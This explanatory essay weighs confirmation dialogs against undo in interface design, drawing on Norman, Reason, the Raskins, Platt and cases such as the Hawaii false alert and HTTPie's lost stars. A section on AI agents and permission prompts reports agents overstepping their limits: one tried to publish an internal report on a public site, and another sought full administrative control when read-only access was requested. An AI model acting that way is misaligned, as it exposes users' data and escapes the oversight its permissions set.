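# Confirmation dialogs versus undo as safeguards against mistaken actions

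## The basic ideas of error, confirmation and undo

A confirmation dialog is a prompt, usually worded like "Are you sure you want to delete this file?", that holds back a requested action until the person agrees to it again. Undo is a command that returns a system to the state it had before an action. People regularly do things on computers that they did not mean to do, or that they meant to do but should not have, and both safeguards protect against these errors. The dialog appears before the action takes effect, while undo is used afterward. Interface designers have argued for decades about which protects better, and much of the argument concerns what a person knows before and after the action.

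### One deleted file

Suppose someone is clearing out a folder that holds two spreadsheets, "budget" and "budget old". They mean to delete the old one but delete "budget" instead.

On a system with a confirmation dialog, a person selects a file and presses Delete, and perhaps half a second later a box appears with a question and two buttons. The file is still in its folder, so there is no visible sign of a mistake yet. The person knows only what they knew when they pressed the key, plus whatever the box displays. If the box shows the file's name and they read it, they may stop. If they press OK, the file is deleted, and discovering the mistake later does not help unless the system has kept a copy.

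In *The Design of Everyday Things* (revised in 2013), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman tells a standard joke about a person who asks to delete "my most important file", confirms it twice, the second time with some impatience, and swears when the file disappears. Norman thinks requests for confirmation usually come at the wrong time, because someone who has just asked for an operation is normally certain they want it. They are also thinking more about the action (deleting) than the object (which file).

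In a system with undo and no dialog, the file vanishes from the folder as soon as the person presses Delete, but the system has only moved it to a folder called Trash. The person carries on working and notices the mistake only when they see "budget old" still in the folder, or on Thursday, when they look for the budget and cannot find it. By then they know what the deletion did, which they did not know when they pressed the key. They open the Trash and put the file back.

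The dialog therefore demands attention at every deletion, rather than only after the wrong ones, as undo does. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, a set of course notes on interface design, puts the chance of an error at each step of a well-learned procedure at typically 1 to 5 per cent, depending on context. At 2 per cent, a dialog on every deletion interrupts 98 correct deletions for every two wrong ones. The notes favor undo in general, as do many designers. But undo works only if the person notices the error while the old state still exists. Norman grants that undoing is sometimes impossible and sometimes works only immediately after the action.

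### Slips and mistakes

A slip is an error in which the person has the right intention but carries out the wrong action, as when someone knows which file to delete but clicks one row too high and deletes the wrong budget. A mistake is an error in which the person does what they intended, but the intention is wrong, as when someone deletes "budget" because they wrongly believe it is last year's version.

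Norman developed this division between slips and mistakes with the British psychologist James Reason, and researchers now use it to study industrial, aviation and medical accidents. In ordinary English a slip is a kind of mistake, but here the two categories don't overlap. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether the plan achieved what the person wanted. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the normal dose, not knowing that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, has made a mistake. Reason also separates out lapses, in which a person forgets to do something, as when a nurse forgets to give a dose on time. Norman counts lapses as slips. Confirmation dialogs and undo commands do little about lapses, because there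 is no action to confirm or reverse.

Experts slip more often than beginners because they do familiar tasks automatically, with their minds elsewhere, while beginners have to watch what they are doing. Reason estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are what he calls strong habit intrusions, where a familiar routine takes over from the one the person intended. His examples range from trivial to fatal. The severity of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the lapse in attention that caused it. In Wales in 1982, a driver took a double-decker bus under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died.

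Why might a prompt that appears a second after a command catch neither kind of error?

The MIT notes explain that if a confirmation box follows every deletion, experienced users come to expect it and learn to press Delete and then OK without thinking in between. When they start a deletion through a slip, they therefore confirm it automatically too.

Norman allows that a dialog can catch some slips. In his example, he means to type a capital W but holds down Command instead of Shift, which gives the command to close the window. He was expecting a letter on the screen, so the confirmation box surprises him, and he cancels. The person with the two spreadsheets gets no such surprise, because they pressed Delete and expected a box about deleting. The only sign of the mistake is the file name in the box. So a dialog seems much better at catching a wrong action than the right action on the wrong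 object, at least when the person performs that action all the time.

With a mistake, the person still believes the plan is right. Someone who thinks "budget" is the old version will, if the box makes them think at all, think the same thing again and press OK. Norman finds warning messages "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes", and gives a case of his own in which he closes a window that he takes for a page of finished notes. He chooses not to save, without reading the box, because he knew the box was coming. The window was a different one, with unsaved work in it. (He classes this as a tangle of both types: losing track of which window was active was a memory slip, and deciding not to read the box was a mistake.)

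The same thing happened at a much larger scale in January 2018, when an employee in Hawaii sent out a false missile alert through software that had a confirmation step. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), this was a mistake from the employee's perspective, meaning that the employee intended to send the alert. Asking again whether to send it could hardly have changed that. The US Federal Communications Commission criticised the software because drills and real alerts shared the same interface, confirmation sequence and wording, and because a single employee could both issue an alert and confirm it. Nothing in the prompt could have corrected a false belief about whether a drill or a real alert was under way. To stop a mistake, a dialog would have to supply a fact that the person lacks, such as that somebody edited "budget" this morning.

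The distinction between slips and mistakes also matters for undo. People often notice a slip quickly because the result does not look like what they were trying to do. Mistakes are harder to see. In *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, Darby (2014) quotes him as writing that they "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and that people may dispute them even after they are noticed. A one-step undo will fix most stray clicks, but it does little for someone who learns in March that the file they deleted in January was the only copy of the budget. To recover that file, the system would have to keep old states for months.

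### Habituation and habit

People who say that users "get used to" dialogs are usually talking about two processes at once.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The standard scientific definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. Someone who no longer notices the fortieth dialog box of the day can still see normally. The response can recover after a time without the stimulus, which is one reason to think that a rare prompt stays more effective than a frequent one.

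A habit is a learned action that a particular cue sets off automatically. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habit from habituation, which concerns attention rather than behaviour. Habituation is involuntary and needs no reward, and biologists have found it in every organism they have examined, including single-celled ones. People acquire a habit by repeatedly pairing an act with a cue and getting a satisfying result. In a confirmation dialog, the cue is the box, the act is pressing OK, and the satisfying result is getting on with one's work.

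Habituation and habit both end in the same click, but a habituated person has stopped taking in the box, while a person acting from habit clicks whether they take it in or not. They may read the file name and realise their mistake too late to stop their finger. This difference suggests changing the box's appearance to counter habituation, and requiring a different response each time, such as typing the file's name, to counter habit. Researchers have measured both processes in people facing computer warnings, and how well either repair works has to be judged from those experiments.

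### Restoring, compensating and neither

Undo is easy for a file in the Trash because retrieving it restores exactly what was there before, but many other actions cannot be reversed exactly.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The person who wants it back must already have the authority to restore it without another person's intervention. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The deleted budget meets these requirements if it is in the user's own Trash and no one outside has acted on its absence. A log of every change may provide a full record but still give the user no way to restore anything. Restoring a whole file to last night's saved version can also wipe out what a colleague added this morning.

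Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. For example, if a shop charges a customer twice and refunds the second payment, the balance is right again. But the statement shows an extra charge and a refund, and the customer was without the money for some days. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines an action as compensable when it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. The refund alone would not meet that standard if the double charge had made the customer's rent payment fail. Waghmare and Sufi note that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

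An action is irreversible when those able to act can neither reverse its effects nor adequately compensate for them. For example, a sender may be able to delete a message from the recipient's inbox, but a recipient who has already read it will still know what it said. *Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible when compensation is possible but its cost is prohibitive, which seems right for practical purposes.

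The same kind of action may be reversible in one case and not in another, depending on its content and on who is in a position to repair it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from agents' errors, treats a cancellation message as a way to offset a mistaken notification. That works for a meeting announced at the wrong hour, but not for a message that reveals a colleague's salary. The same paper lists a completed financial settlement as irreversible, although shops refund payments every day. The difference is presumably whether the person or organization holding the money is willing to return it.

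The word "undo" on a menu is therefore a poor guide to what a person can take back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe undo by its consequences as well as by the command it reverses. It gives the example of a programmer reverting a local file, which does not retract a release already sent to users.

### Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file editors, databases and email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and the details to use, such as the delete command and the name of a file. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next call. A task may take a handful of calls or many hundreds.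 A permission prompt is a pause in which the software shows the user a call and waits for a yes or no before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's programming agent as requiring approval by default, in March 2026, for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

A permission prompt looks like the old dialog, but the person answering it did not choose the action. Norman objected that confirmation comes when people have just decided and are sure. An agent's user has decided on a task and may be learning of this particular step for the first time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Another user requested read-only access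 to billing records, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both. A permission prompt would have told those users something they did not know, which the dialog about the budget file rarely does, so the case for confirmation is stronger here. The prompt is also harder to answer, because working out what somebody else's command will do can take minutes and some expertise, whereas recognising the name of one's own file takes a glance.

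The other change is the number of prompts. Anthropic writes that they call for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approve 97 per cent of them. The company takes this figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. It published the number while arguing for a product with fewer prompts, and it concedes that most of the commands were probably safe and routine. If so, a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too, so the approval rate alone cannot show whether people considered their answers. Still, hundreds of near-identical prompts that almost all deserve the same answer are close to ideal conditions for both habituation and habit. The resulting decline in scrutiny, as a person answers more and more permission prompts, is usually called approval fatigue.

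Undo cannot correct every mistake that confirmation prompts fail to prevent. Within a few minutes, an agent with access to a company's files, payments and email can edit a document, make a payment and send a message to a customer. The user can restore the document, but the recipient may not return the payment, and the customer may read the message before the user does.

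## The case for replacing confirmation with undo

Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, thought that confirmation dialogs fail because people form habits, a tendency that good design otherwise relies on. His son Aza, also an interface designer, made the same case in 2007. David Platt, who taught programming at Harvard, had made a blunter version of it in a 2005 column for software developers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

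1. People who give a command nearly always mean it, so the right answer to "Are you sure?" is nearly always yes.
2. After enough repetitions, the command and the yes become a single movement, which people finish without thinking once they have started it.
3. When the command is wrong, they therefore say yes before they have noticed anything, and the dialog fails in the rare case it exists for.
4. Every correct command, meanwhile, costs an extra click and an interruption.
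5. Undo costs nothing when the command was right. Only people who have made an error spend time on it, and they decide after seeing what the command did.
6. So software should carry out the command at once and let people take it back.

### Norman, the Raskins and Platt

Part of this argument is older than the Raskins' version. Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) derives rules for designing systems from the kinds of slips people make. He wanted to make errors rarer and their effects smaller, and the second aim leads to undo. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists among Norman's conclusions that people will make errors, "so make the system insensitive to them". Another conclusion is that designers should avoid overlapping command sequences, because one sequence can capture another. A confirmation step doesn't separate a correct deletion from a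 mistaken one, since both consist of Delete and then OK.

In a later commentary, Norman discussed the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which went into a fatal tumble in 1988 after a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The magazine *Science* put this down to bad luck. Norman replied that if electrical noise had garbled the command, people would have faulted the designers for not protecting against it, and that human error is at least as predictable as noise. By this reasoning, a confirmation dialog looks like weak protection because it relies on the person who made the error to notice it a second later.

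The psychological basis for this case comes from Jef Raskin. His *Looking for a Humane Interface* (1997) starts from the finding that people can, with few exceptions, be conscious of only one thing at a time, so anything else they do at that moment has to be automatic. He concluded that people should be able to operate software by habit and keep their attention on their work. In *Usability issues for a humane interface*, he calls an action a "gesture" if a person finishes it without conscious thought once they have started, such as typing the letter "t" for a beginner or the whole word "the" for a more experienced typist.

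Gestures grow with practice, then, and they can grow to include the answer to a prompt. Aza Raskin's example, in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, is closing a window and dismissing the box that follows, which "our hands have memorized" as one continuous movement. (Both Raskins call this habituation, although it is closer to what Vance and colleagues call habit.)

In *The Humane Interface* (2000), Raskin considers breaking up the gesture with an unpredictable prompt, but rejects the idea. Such a prompt keeps people from forming a habitual response, but it also gives them something new to attend to, and they may forget to ask themselves whether the original command was right. (The first printing had "can" for "cannot" at the crucial point and left out the sentence about forgetting. Raskin corrected both in a list of errata that May.) His son uses the same reasoning against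 prompts that make people type a name. If this reasoning is correct, neither predictable nor unpredictable prompts can be relied on to make people reconsider the command.

In his 1997 article, Jef Raskin also proposed measuring the waste by dividing the time that the minimum necessary input would take by the time people actually have to spend. A box that only lets the user press Enter scores zero, because pressing it gives the computer no information. A confirmation dialog has two buttons, so in theory it scores slightly higher. Suppose that 2 deletions in 100 are wrong and the user cancels exactly those two. Each answer then carries about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the user presses OK every time, the answers carry no information.

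Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, is more concerned with users' time. He thinks it is far more efficient to repair the few errors that occur than to interrupt everyone in the hope of preventing them. With the same 2 errors in 100 deletions, a prompt on every deletion requires 100 answers, while undo requires two repairs. Even if the prompt caught every error, undo would take more time overall only if a repair took more than 50 times as long as an answer. At two seconds an answer, that allows 100 seconds to find a file in the trash and put it back.

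Platt also deals with mistakes, which the argument from habit does not cover. He says programmers add prompts because they think users don't understand what their commands will do, but that a prompt will confuse such users more. Undo lets them try the command and look at the result, which Platt regards as the main way people learn a program. Etude, an early text editor, had an undo key for a similar reason. According to *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, people who feared an unrecoverable error became timid with a system, and the key was one of the ways the designers tried to relieve that anxiety.

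The claim that people attend to one thing at a time came from experimental psychology, but the claim that they therefore confirm wrong commands came mostly from the writers' own experience. Platt calls confirmation dialogs "completely ineffective" on the evidence that he has never clicked No in relief or seen anyone else do it. Norman has done so, when a dialog stopped him from accidentally closing a window, so Platt's phrase is too strong. Even if dialogs catch a few slips, undo is still the better safeguard wherever people notice more of their errors afterwards than a dialog would have caught, and can reverse them easily.

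### A lost memo

The technology writer Simson Garfinkel had read Raskin's book shortly before he lost the minutes of a board meeting. *Undo me!*, his June 2000 article in Salon, describes how he was taking the minutes on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer that could "beam" a memo to another one nearby. An hour into the meeting, a board member asked him for a copy. He meant to choose Beam Memo from the menu but chose Delete Memo instead. He took the confirmation box to be asking whether to beam the memo, so he pressed OK and deleted it.

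The dialog was there to stop exactly this slip, but Garfinkel looked at the box and read into it the question he was expecting, rather than simply clicking by reflex. That fits Raskin's point about attention better than his point about gestures. It is also a worse result for the dialog, because it suggests that even someone who glances at the text may not take it in. However, this is one story, told by a man who already agreed with Raskin, and people rarely write columns about memos that a dialog saved.

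The Palm had an undo command that could reverse changes to a memo's text but could not restore a deleted memo.

### What undo has to be like

The argument therefore holds only if people can see that they can undo an action, they have enough time to do so, and the command works every time. A program with an Undo command in its Edit menu may not meet these conditions.

Aza Raskin's model was Gmail as it worked in 2007. When someone deleted a message, Gmail immediately moved it from the inbox to the trash and displayed a notice saying so, with an Undo link. Someone who had deleted the wrong message could get it back with one click, without knowing where deleted messages go. If they ignored the link, they could still retrieve the message from the trash later. The link is good for a slip that the person notices at once, while the trash also helps someone who deleted a message on purpose and later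 needs it.

Google had not consistently replaced confirmation with undo. Gmail still showed a warning when someone removed a label, and Google Calendar had a confirmation dialog for deleting an event but no undo. The dialog named the event, but Raskin still deleted the wrong ones, and afterwards he could not always tell which events he had lost. An undo command would have restored the event and shown him what it was.

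People disagreed from the start about how far back undo should go. A reader of A List Apart argued that people almost always realise within a second or two that they have destroyed their work, so undoing the last action is enough. Another asked whether she should be able to restore something she had deleted ten years ago. A case in Garfinkel's article is evidence against one-step undo. A user of the household accounts program Quicken accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909. Quicken had no undo, and he spent several hours working out why a transaction had disappeared while his register still balanced. Garfinkel thinks an undo for the last transaction would have saved the user the trouble. Perhaps it would have, if he had noticed the problem before entering another transaction. Since he didn't know what he had changed, a list of recent changes seems safer.

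As for reliability, Garfinkel gives a small test of Microsoft Word as it was in 2000:

- Type a paragraph, select it and copy it.
- Cut the last sentence.
- Undo the cut.
- Paste at the end of the paragraph.

The user expects to paste the whole paragraph but gets only the last sentence, because cutting that sentence replaced the paragraph on the clipboard, and Word's undo restored the document but not the clipboard. No work is lost, but Garfinkel complains that people cannot depend on a command that works in some places and not in others. *Universal Undo* (2012) argues that if each program keeps its own history, people cannot develop a habit of pressing undo whenever something goes wrong, because they first have to work out which program the error was in. Jef Raskin had wanted a single undo for the whole computer. His theory required one, since it held that undo, like any other command, should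 be a gesture.

Habits can also defeat undo. For years, the Macintosh trash can icon bulged as soon as it held a single document. According to AskTog, a website on interaction design, users got into the habit of emptying the trash immediately after putting something in it, so they could no longer get it back. They followed a reversible step with an irreversible one out of habit, much as other people click OK after Delete.

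Platt says that if designers implement undo properly, emptying the trash is the only destructive operation left in the system, and he wanted it to work differently from every other command. In the Windows of the time, "Empty Recycle Bin" sat next to "Explore" on a menu, and he thought the confirmation box was needed only because the two were so close together. He would have required a special action, such as clicking with a key held down, or better, had the bin delete old files automatically after a period the user could set. He most disliked prompts for actions that people could already reverse, and such prompts were still in use years after his column. Programming in the Twenty-First Century's *Are You Sure?* notes that in iOS 8, Apple's phone software, tapping the trash can under a photo still brought up a "Delete Photo?" button, although pressing it only moved the photo to an album of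 recent deletions.

### The early objections

Most of the standard objections appeared quickly, many of them in the comments under Aza Raskin's article. Those about development cost and private data have reasonable answers. Those about shared documents, unnoticed errors and effects outside the system are harder to answer, and they limit where undo can replace confirmation.

Undo is harder to build than a dialog. Garfinkel, writing as a programmer, explains that the software has to remember every change to the user's data, and that few of the frameworks programmers used in 2000 helped with this. Aza Raskin himself calls the warning the path of least resistance. This difficulty helps explain why companies don't build undo, but it doesn't make dialogs any better at preventing loss. Undo for deletion can also be simple to build. Several readers described marking a database record as deleted without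 removing it, so that undo only has to clear the mark. Disk space was already becoming less of a constraint too. Hart (2001), in *Taking advantage of reflexive responses*, pointed out that few people came close to filling the disks in new computers, and proposed moving deleted files to a special folder where the oldest would eventually expire.

Undo can be hard to build when it has to cover everything. Jef Raskin's last project, Archy, was meant to have undo throughout. According to an account of the project's collapse quoted on the online forum Future of Coding, the features around universal undo made Archy more complex than any operating system the speaker knew of, and too much for its small team.

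In some programs, undo also burdens the user. When someone proposed removing confirmation dialogs from the 3D modelling program Blender, an objector replied in Blender's *Remove confirmation dialogs Save or Delete* that the delete key is very easy to hit by accident, and that in a heavy scene even selecting or deleting can take several seconds or crash the program. The calculation that favours undo depends on repairs being easy and successful. In a scene like that, a repair may be slow and may fail, so a dialog is a sensible stopgap until the software improves.

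The privacy objection is that people sometimes delete things because they want them gone. A reader of A List Apart answered that the software can tell the user they have, say, ten minutes to undo the deletion, and then erase the data for good. That seems right for slips, but it helps less when someone deletes the wrong medical record and finds out next week. A longer limit would help them, but it would also keep everyone else's unwanted data for longer. A confirmation dialog is no better here, because someone who is wrong about which record to delete will probably confirm, and the dialog gives them no way to reverse the deletion afterward.

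Shared documents raise a problem that a time limit can't solve. One reader described accidentally deleting other people's text in Gobby, an editor in which several people work on a document at once. Gobby had no undo, and he could not work out whether other people should be able to reverse his deletion or only he should, or what should happen if somebody had already typed where the text had been. *Reflections on Undo*, from 1996, attributes the difficulty to the time between the wrong action and the decision to reverse it, when others may have acted on the same object. If they have, not everyone will want the earlier state back. The reader suggested dividing the document into parts that people could revert separately, which would reduce the number of conflicts but not settle what to do when one happens.

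Undo also depends on somebody noticing. A commenter on *Undo is better than Confirm* would keep confirmation for actions whose effects are hard to see. The reply open to the Raskins is that a dialog does not help much with unnoticed errors either, since people who have not noticed anything wrong will press OK. For mistakes that is mostly true. It is less convincing for a slip with an invisible result, such as a stray click that changes a setting on some other page. There the box may be the only sign that anything has happened. (A message after the event, with an undo link, would also be a sign, and would not hold anyone up.)

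The argument is weakest when an action has effects outside the system. Platt observes that nobody has to confirm buying groceries, because it is easy to return them. But returning groceries compensates for the purchase rather than undoing it, and with email there may be nothing to return. Some of Aza Raskin's readers wanted a way to call back a sent message, which in practice means delaying delivery. Another objected that people who use email for urgent business would not put up with the delay. Raskin's conclusion is narrower than his title. He says that designers always mean undo when a user is deleting their work, and the case is strong for work that exists only on the user's own system. The principles of Raskin's firm, Humanized, which shmula (2007) reproduces, go much further and include the promise that "any action you take can instantly be undone", which no designer can keep for a message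 someone has already read.

Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, accepted the argument in its narrow form. Artima's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005) is his short post about discarding a half-written reply in Gmail, where the Discard button was right next to Save. Gmail replaced the draft with an "Undo discard" link, which he found "clearly better" than a dialog. This is an easy case for undo because the draft belonged to one person, nobody else had seen it, and its disappearance was obvious. Van Rossum added that there were a number of arguments against the position, especially in the extreme form that Jef Raskin tended to give it, but he did not list them. Artima's *The Humane Interface* (2003), his review of Raskin's book, rejects as untenable Raskin's wish to abolish the distinction between applications. A single undo for the whole computer would be much easier to build without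 that distinction. As long as people use separate programs from separate companies, each company has to build its own undo, and users have to learn which ones they can trust.

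## The case for confirmation that is rare, specific and takes effort

Platt, who dislikes confirmation dialogs, later considered actions that no undo command can reverse. His examples in *This Is Not a Drill* (2018) include ejecting from a fighter plane, amputating a leg, and Hawaii's false missile alert, which the state could rescind without undoing the fright it had caused. He still thought that an "Are you sure?" box never makes anyone stop and think, and he proposed approval by a second person, and perhaps a typed word, instead. These are also confirmations, but they take more effort than a click.

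Defenders of confirmation can accept most of what the Raskins say about habit and still dispute how widely it applies. A habit forms only when someone repeats the same response to the same cue many times. Someone who deletes a database twice a year gets little practice at it, and if they have to type the database's name, the response is different for each database.

When a loss would be large and permanent, a prompt like this can be worth having even if it usually fails. Suppose, for illustration, that one deletion in 100 is a mistake, that typing the name takes ten seconds, and that it stops only a fifth of the mistakes. People would then spend 5,000 seconds typing, or about 83 minutes, for each mistake prevented. That is too long to spend protecting a file they could restore from the Trash, but well worth it for a database with no backup.

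### When to ask, and in what words

Apple, Microsoft and IBM all publish design guidelines that agree with the Raskins about everyday actions. Apple's *Alerts* tells developers not to display an alert every time someone deletes an email or a file, because the person meant to discard it and can undo the deletion. It recommends an alert when someone takes an uncommon destructive action that they can't undo, in case they started it by accident. Microsoft likewise notes that deleting a file in Windows usually needs no confirmation, since the Recycle Bin keeps it. *Remove*, from IBM's Carbon Design System, matches the safeguard to how much people lose and whether they can reverse the deletion. A reversible deletion may need no dialog, an irreversible one with some loss gets a plain dialog, and an irreversible one with significant loss requires the user to type the resource's name.

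A confirmation prompt has to be rare for the person who answers it. Holst (2017) warns in *3 Strategies for Handling Accidental ‘Taps’ on Touch Devices* that the total number of times an action occurs can mislead designers. If a thousand people each close one account, a dialog suits them because they don't know the screen, which makes them more likely to press the wrong thing, and they have had no chance to form a habit. An administrator who closes a thousand accounts will probably soon stop reading the dialog.

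In *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces*, Ponamarev points out that people who see "Are you sure?" are unlikely to have any doubts. He recommends putting the action and the thing it affects in the dialog's title, and repeating the detail on the button, so that it reads "Pay $97" rather than "Confirm". Someone who typed an extra zero would then see "Pay $970" on the button and might notice the mistake. Elastic's *Confirmation prompts* prefers "Discard 7 changes?" to "Exit without saving?" for a similar reason. Unlike Ponamarev, it advises against putting names in titles, because users can choose very long ones.

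Designers also have to decide what happens when someone presses Return. Apple used to suggest making Cancel the default button, so that people would have to choose the destructive one on purpose. It revised its advice on these buttons in February 2024, and now tells developers not to make Cancel the default, and to have no default at all if they want people to read the alert. It makes an exception for commands such as Empty Trash, where the person has deliberately chosen the destructive action and Apple gives priority to the convenience of confirming with Return. But people have nearly always chosen the action deliberately, which was Norman's objection to confirmation. A Mac user could easily learn to choose Empty Trash and press Return as a single gesture, and Empty Trash is the one command that Platt considered truly destructive.

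### The right object and the right decision

A person about to delete a database may have selected the wrong one, or may be mistaken in wanting to delete it. Requiring them to type the database's name addresses the first error, because it checks the database's identity. Addressing the second requires a check on their intention.

Suppose an engineer has two databases open in separate browser windows. "test-db" holds scratch data that she wants to delete, and "prod-db" holds her company's live orders. She clicks in the wrong window and presses Delete on prod-db. A box appears with the instruction "Type prod-db to delete this database". As she starts typing the name, she realises it's the wrong database. If she skips the instruction and types "test-db" from memory, the Delete button stays grey because the names don't match, and she finds the mistake when she looks up to see why.

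Now suppose she is in a hurry. She double-clicks the name in the instruction, copies it and pastes it into the field. The software compares "prod-db" with "prod-db", finds a match and deletes the orders. The check works only if the engineer enters the name she has in mind instead of copying the one on the screen.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, uses a typed name for its most drastic command. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, an owner or administrator who wants to delete a repository (a project's files and their history) has to:

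- open a part of the settings page called the "Danger Zone" and choose to delete the repository;
- click once to say that they want to delete it, and again to say that they have read and understood the effects;
- type the repository's name, "to verify that you're deleting the correct repository";
- click a final button.

Linux Handbook says users must type the name and cannot paste it, although GitHub's own instructions don't mention this restriction. Blocking paste would prevent the engineer's shortcut, but someone could still copy the name letter by letter while thinking about something else.

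Requiring the engineer to type the name also doesn't prevent a wrong decision. Suppose she is in the right window and means to delete prod-db because she believes a colleague moved the orders to a new server last night, but the move failed. She types the name correctly and deletes the orders. A line in the box such as "Last order received 40 seconds ago" might have stopped her, because she didn't know that prod-db was still receiving orders.

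An accident in 2022 falls between these cases. The maintainer of HTTPie, a free tool for programmers, explains in *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* that he wanted to hide his organization's empty profile page, as he had just done with his personal one. GitHub keeps a person's profile page in a repository named after the person, but an organization's in one called ".github". He overlooked the difference and made the organization's main project private instead. GitHub then erased the project's 54,000 stars, which are bookmarks that users had added over ten years.

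A confirmation box warned him that he would permanently lose all stars and watchers. But the box looked the same for an empty repository as for a famous one, and he thought he was in an empty one. GitHub's *About repository visibility changes*, written for the edition that companies run on their own servers, tells users to type the repository's name at this step. If the website also required this at the time, it didn't prevent his mistake.

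He thinks the box should have displayed the number of people he was about to lose. He already knew that making a repository private erases its stars, but he expected to lose none, so he would have realized from the number that he was in the wrong repository. To catch the mistake from a name, he would have had to remember what the right repository was called.

GitHub changed the dialog soon after he published his account. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* now describes a series of clicks with no typing, including one to confirm that the repository is the correct one. A series of clicks seems easier to do out of habit than typing a name, so by the defenders' own reasoning it is the weaker check. GitHub's most effortful confirmation guards the deletion of a repository, yet GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days, while it refused to restore HTTPie's stars.

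### Set words, command lines and swipes

Amazon's cloud business, by contrast, publishes design rules under which users by default type the word "confirm", whatever they are deleting (Cloudscape Design System, *Delete with additional confirmation*, 2020). The dialog shows the resource's name in bold and the likely consequences, but the user doesn't have to do anything with either. Typing the word therefore prevents deletion by a stray click, but users will only notice that they chose the wrong resource, or misunderstood what deleting it would do, if they read the dialog.

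Typing a set word also becomes a habit more easily than typing a name. Jef Raskin observed that a practised typist produces "the" as a single gesture, and someone who deletes servers all day could surely come to type "confirm" the same way. Cloudscape limits the pattern to severe deletions, such as those that could cause an outage, so the habit should form more slowly.

There is still a decent argument for the set word. Cloudscape's example of a resource to delete is named "CMRVMLFVHDVHU0". Nobody would remember that name, so anyone who had to enter it would copy it from the screen, and the check would be as ineffective as it was when the engineer pasted "prod-db". Typing a name works best when people chose the name themselves and it means something to them.

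Cloudscape also lets designers disable the text field until the user has completed a necessary step. For example, it suggests recommending a snapshot, a saved copy from which the user could recover the data later. If the user has made the wrong decision, a snapshot helps far more than typing the confirmation word.

On a command line, where people type instructions, the name can be part of the command. Heroku, a company that hosts applications, has a command that permanently destroys an application, with a "confirm" setting that takes the application's name. *【Heroku】アプリを削除したい!(Heroku CLI)*, a Japanese programmer's note from 2022, reproduces the message that appeared when its writer left that setting out. The message warned that the command would delete the application and all its add-ons, and gave instructions to type the application's name or rerun the command with the name after "confirm".

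Heroku describes deleting an application as irreversible. Making people type the application's name to confirm is useful because they don't always include it in the command. Heroku's software can take the name from a setting stored in the terminal window, so someone working in the wrong window could target the wrong application without typing its name. However, anyone who includes the "confirm" setting from the start has answered the prompt in advance, and if they reuse an old command from the terminal's history, they don't type the name again.

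Requiring a swipe instead of a tap helps check that the user meant to act. Holst reports that in usability tests of shopping sites on phones, people often tapped things by accident while scrolling, shifting their grip or following the text with a finger. Amazon had experimented with having customers swipe to place an order, which is hard to do by accident if the swipe doesn't run in the same direction as scrolling. Platt admires ejection seats for a similar reason, because the pilot fires them with a separate handle and a motion used for nothing else. But a swipe doesn't check the order itself, so a customer with the wrong shoes in the basket will swipe as readily as they would have tapped.

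### A second person

The designs so far all depend on the person who may have made the error. Platt wanted Hawaii's alert software to require one operator to request a drill or a real alert and a colleague to authorize it. He also suggested making them type "drill" or "real".

Having to type a word would probably not have helped in January 2018, because the operator believed that the attack was real and would have typed "real". Requiring a colleague's approval is a better safeguard, because a colleague who knew that a drill was under way would have refused a request for a real alert. It is the only one of these designs that can correct a false belief without the software having the correct information. It fails if both people believe the same false thing, or if the second approves whatever the first sends.

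Confirmation by a second person also requires that person to be available. Platt thought an alert could wait for a second person, but a pilot who has to eject could not. Ponamarev gives a more everyday example from GitHub, where one programmer proposes a code change and another reviews it before it is added. He adds that this changes who has to decide, not how dangerous the action is. A reviewer shown a plain "Are you sure?" box has the same problem as anyone else.

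### The Guild Wars objection

Aza Raskin rejected typed confirmation in a 2007 article in A List Apart. His example was the online game Guild Wars, where players had to click a button and then type a character's name to delete it. Raskin argued that this makes players concentrate on the unfamiliar task of typing rather than on whether they want to delete the character. He considered the prompt little better than an ordinary warning, since players end up losing the character with either one. He also found such prompts annoying and slow, but conceded that this mattered little in Guild Wars because players seldom delete characters.

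*The Are You Sure Confirmation Step Your Users Learned to Click Through* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the defenders' reply, using GitHub's deletion step as its example. A practised click isn't enough when users have to type a name, so they have to look at what the dialog says. The post concludes that there is "no autopilot path through this", which goes too far, because users can copy and paste the name. But the reply does answer part of Raskin's objection. When a player has selected the wrong character and has to type its name, concentrating on the typing helps, because the name is exactly what is wrong.

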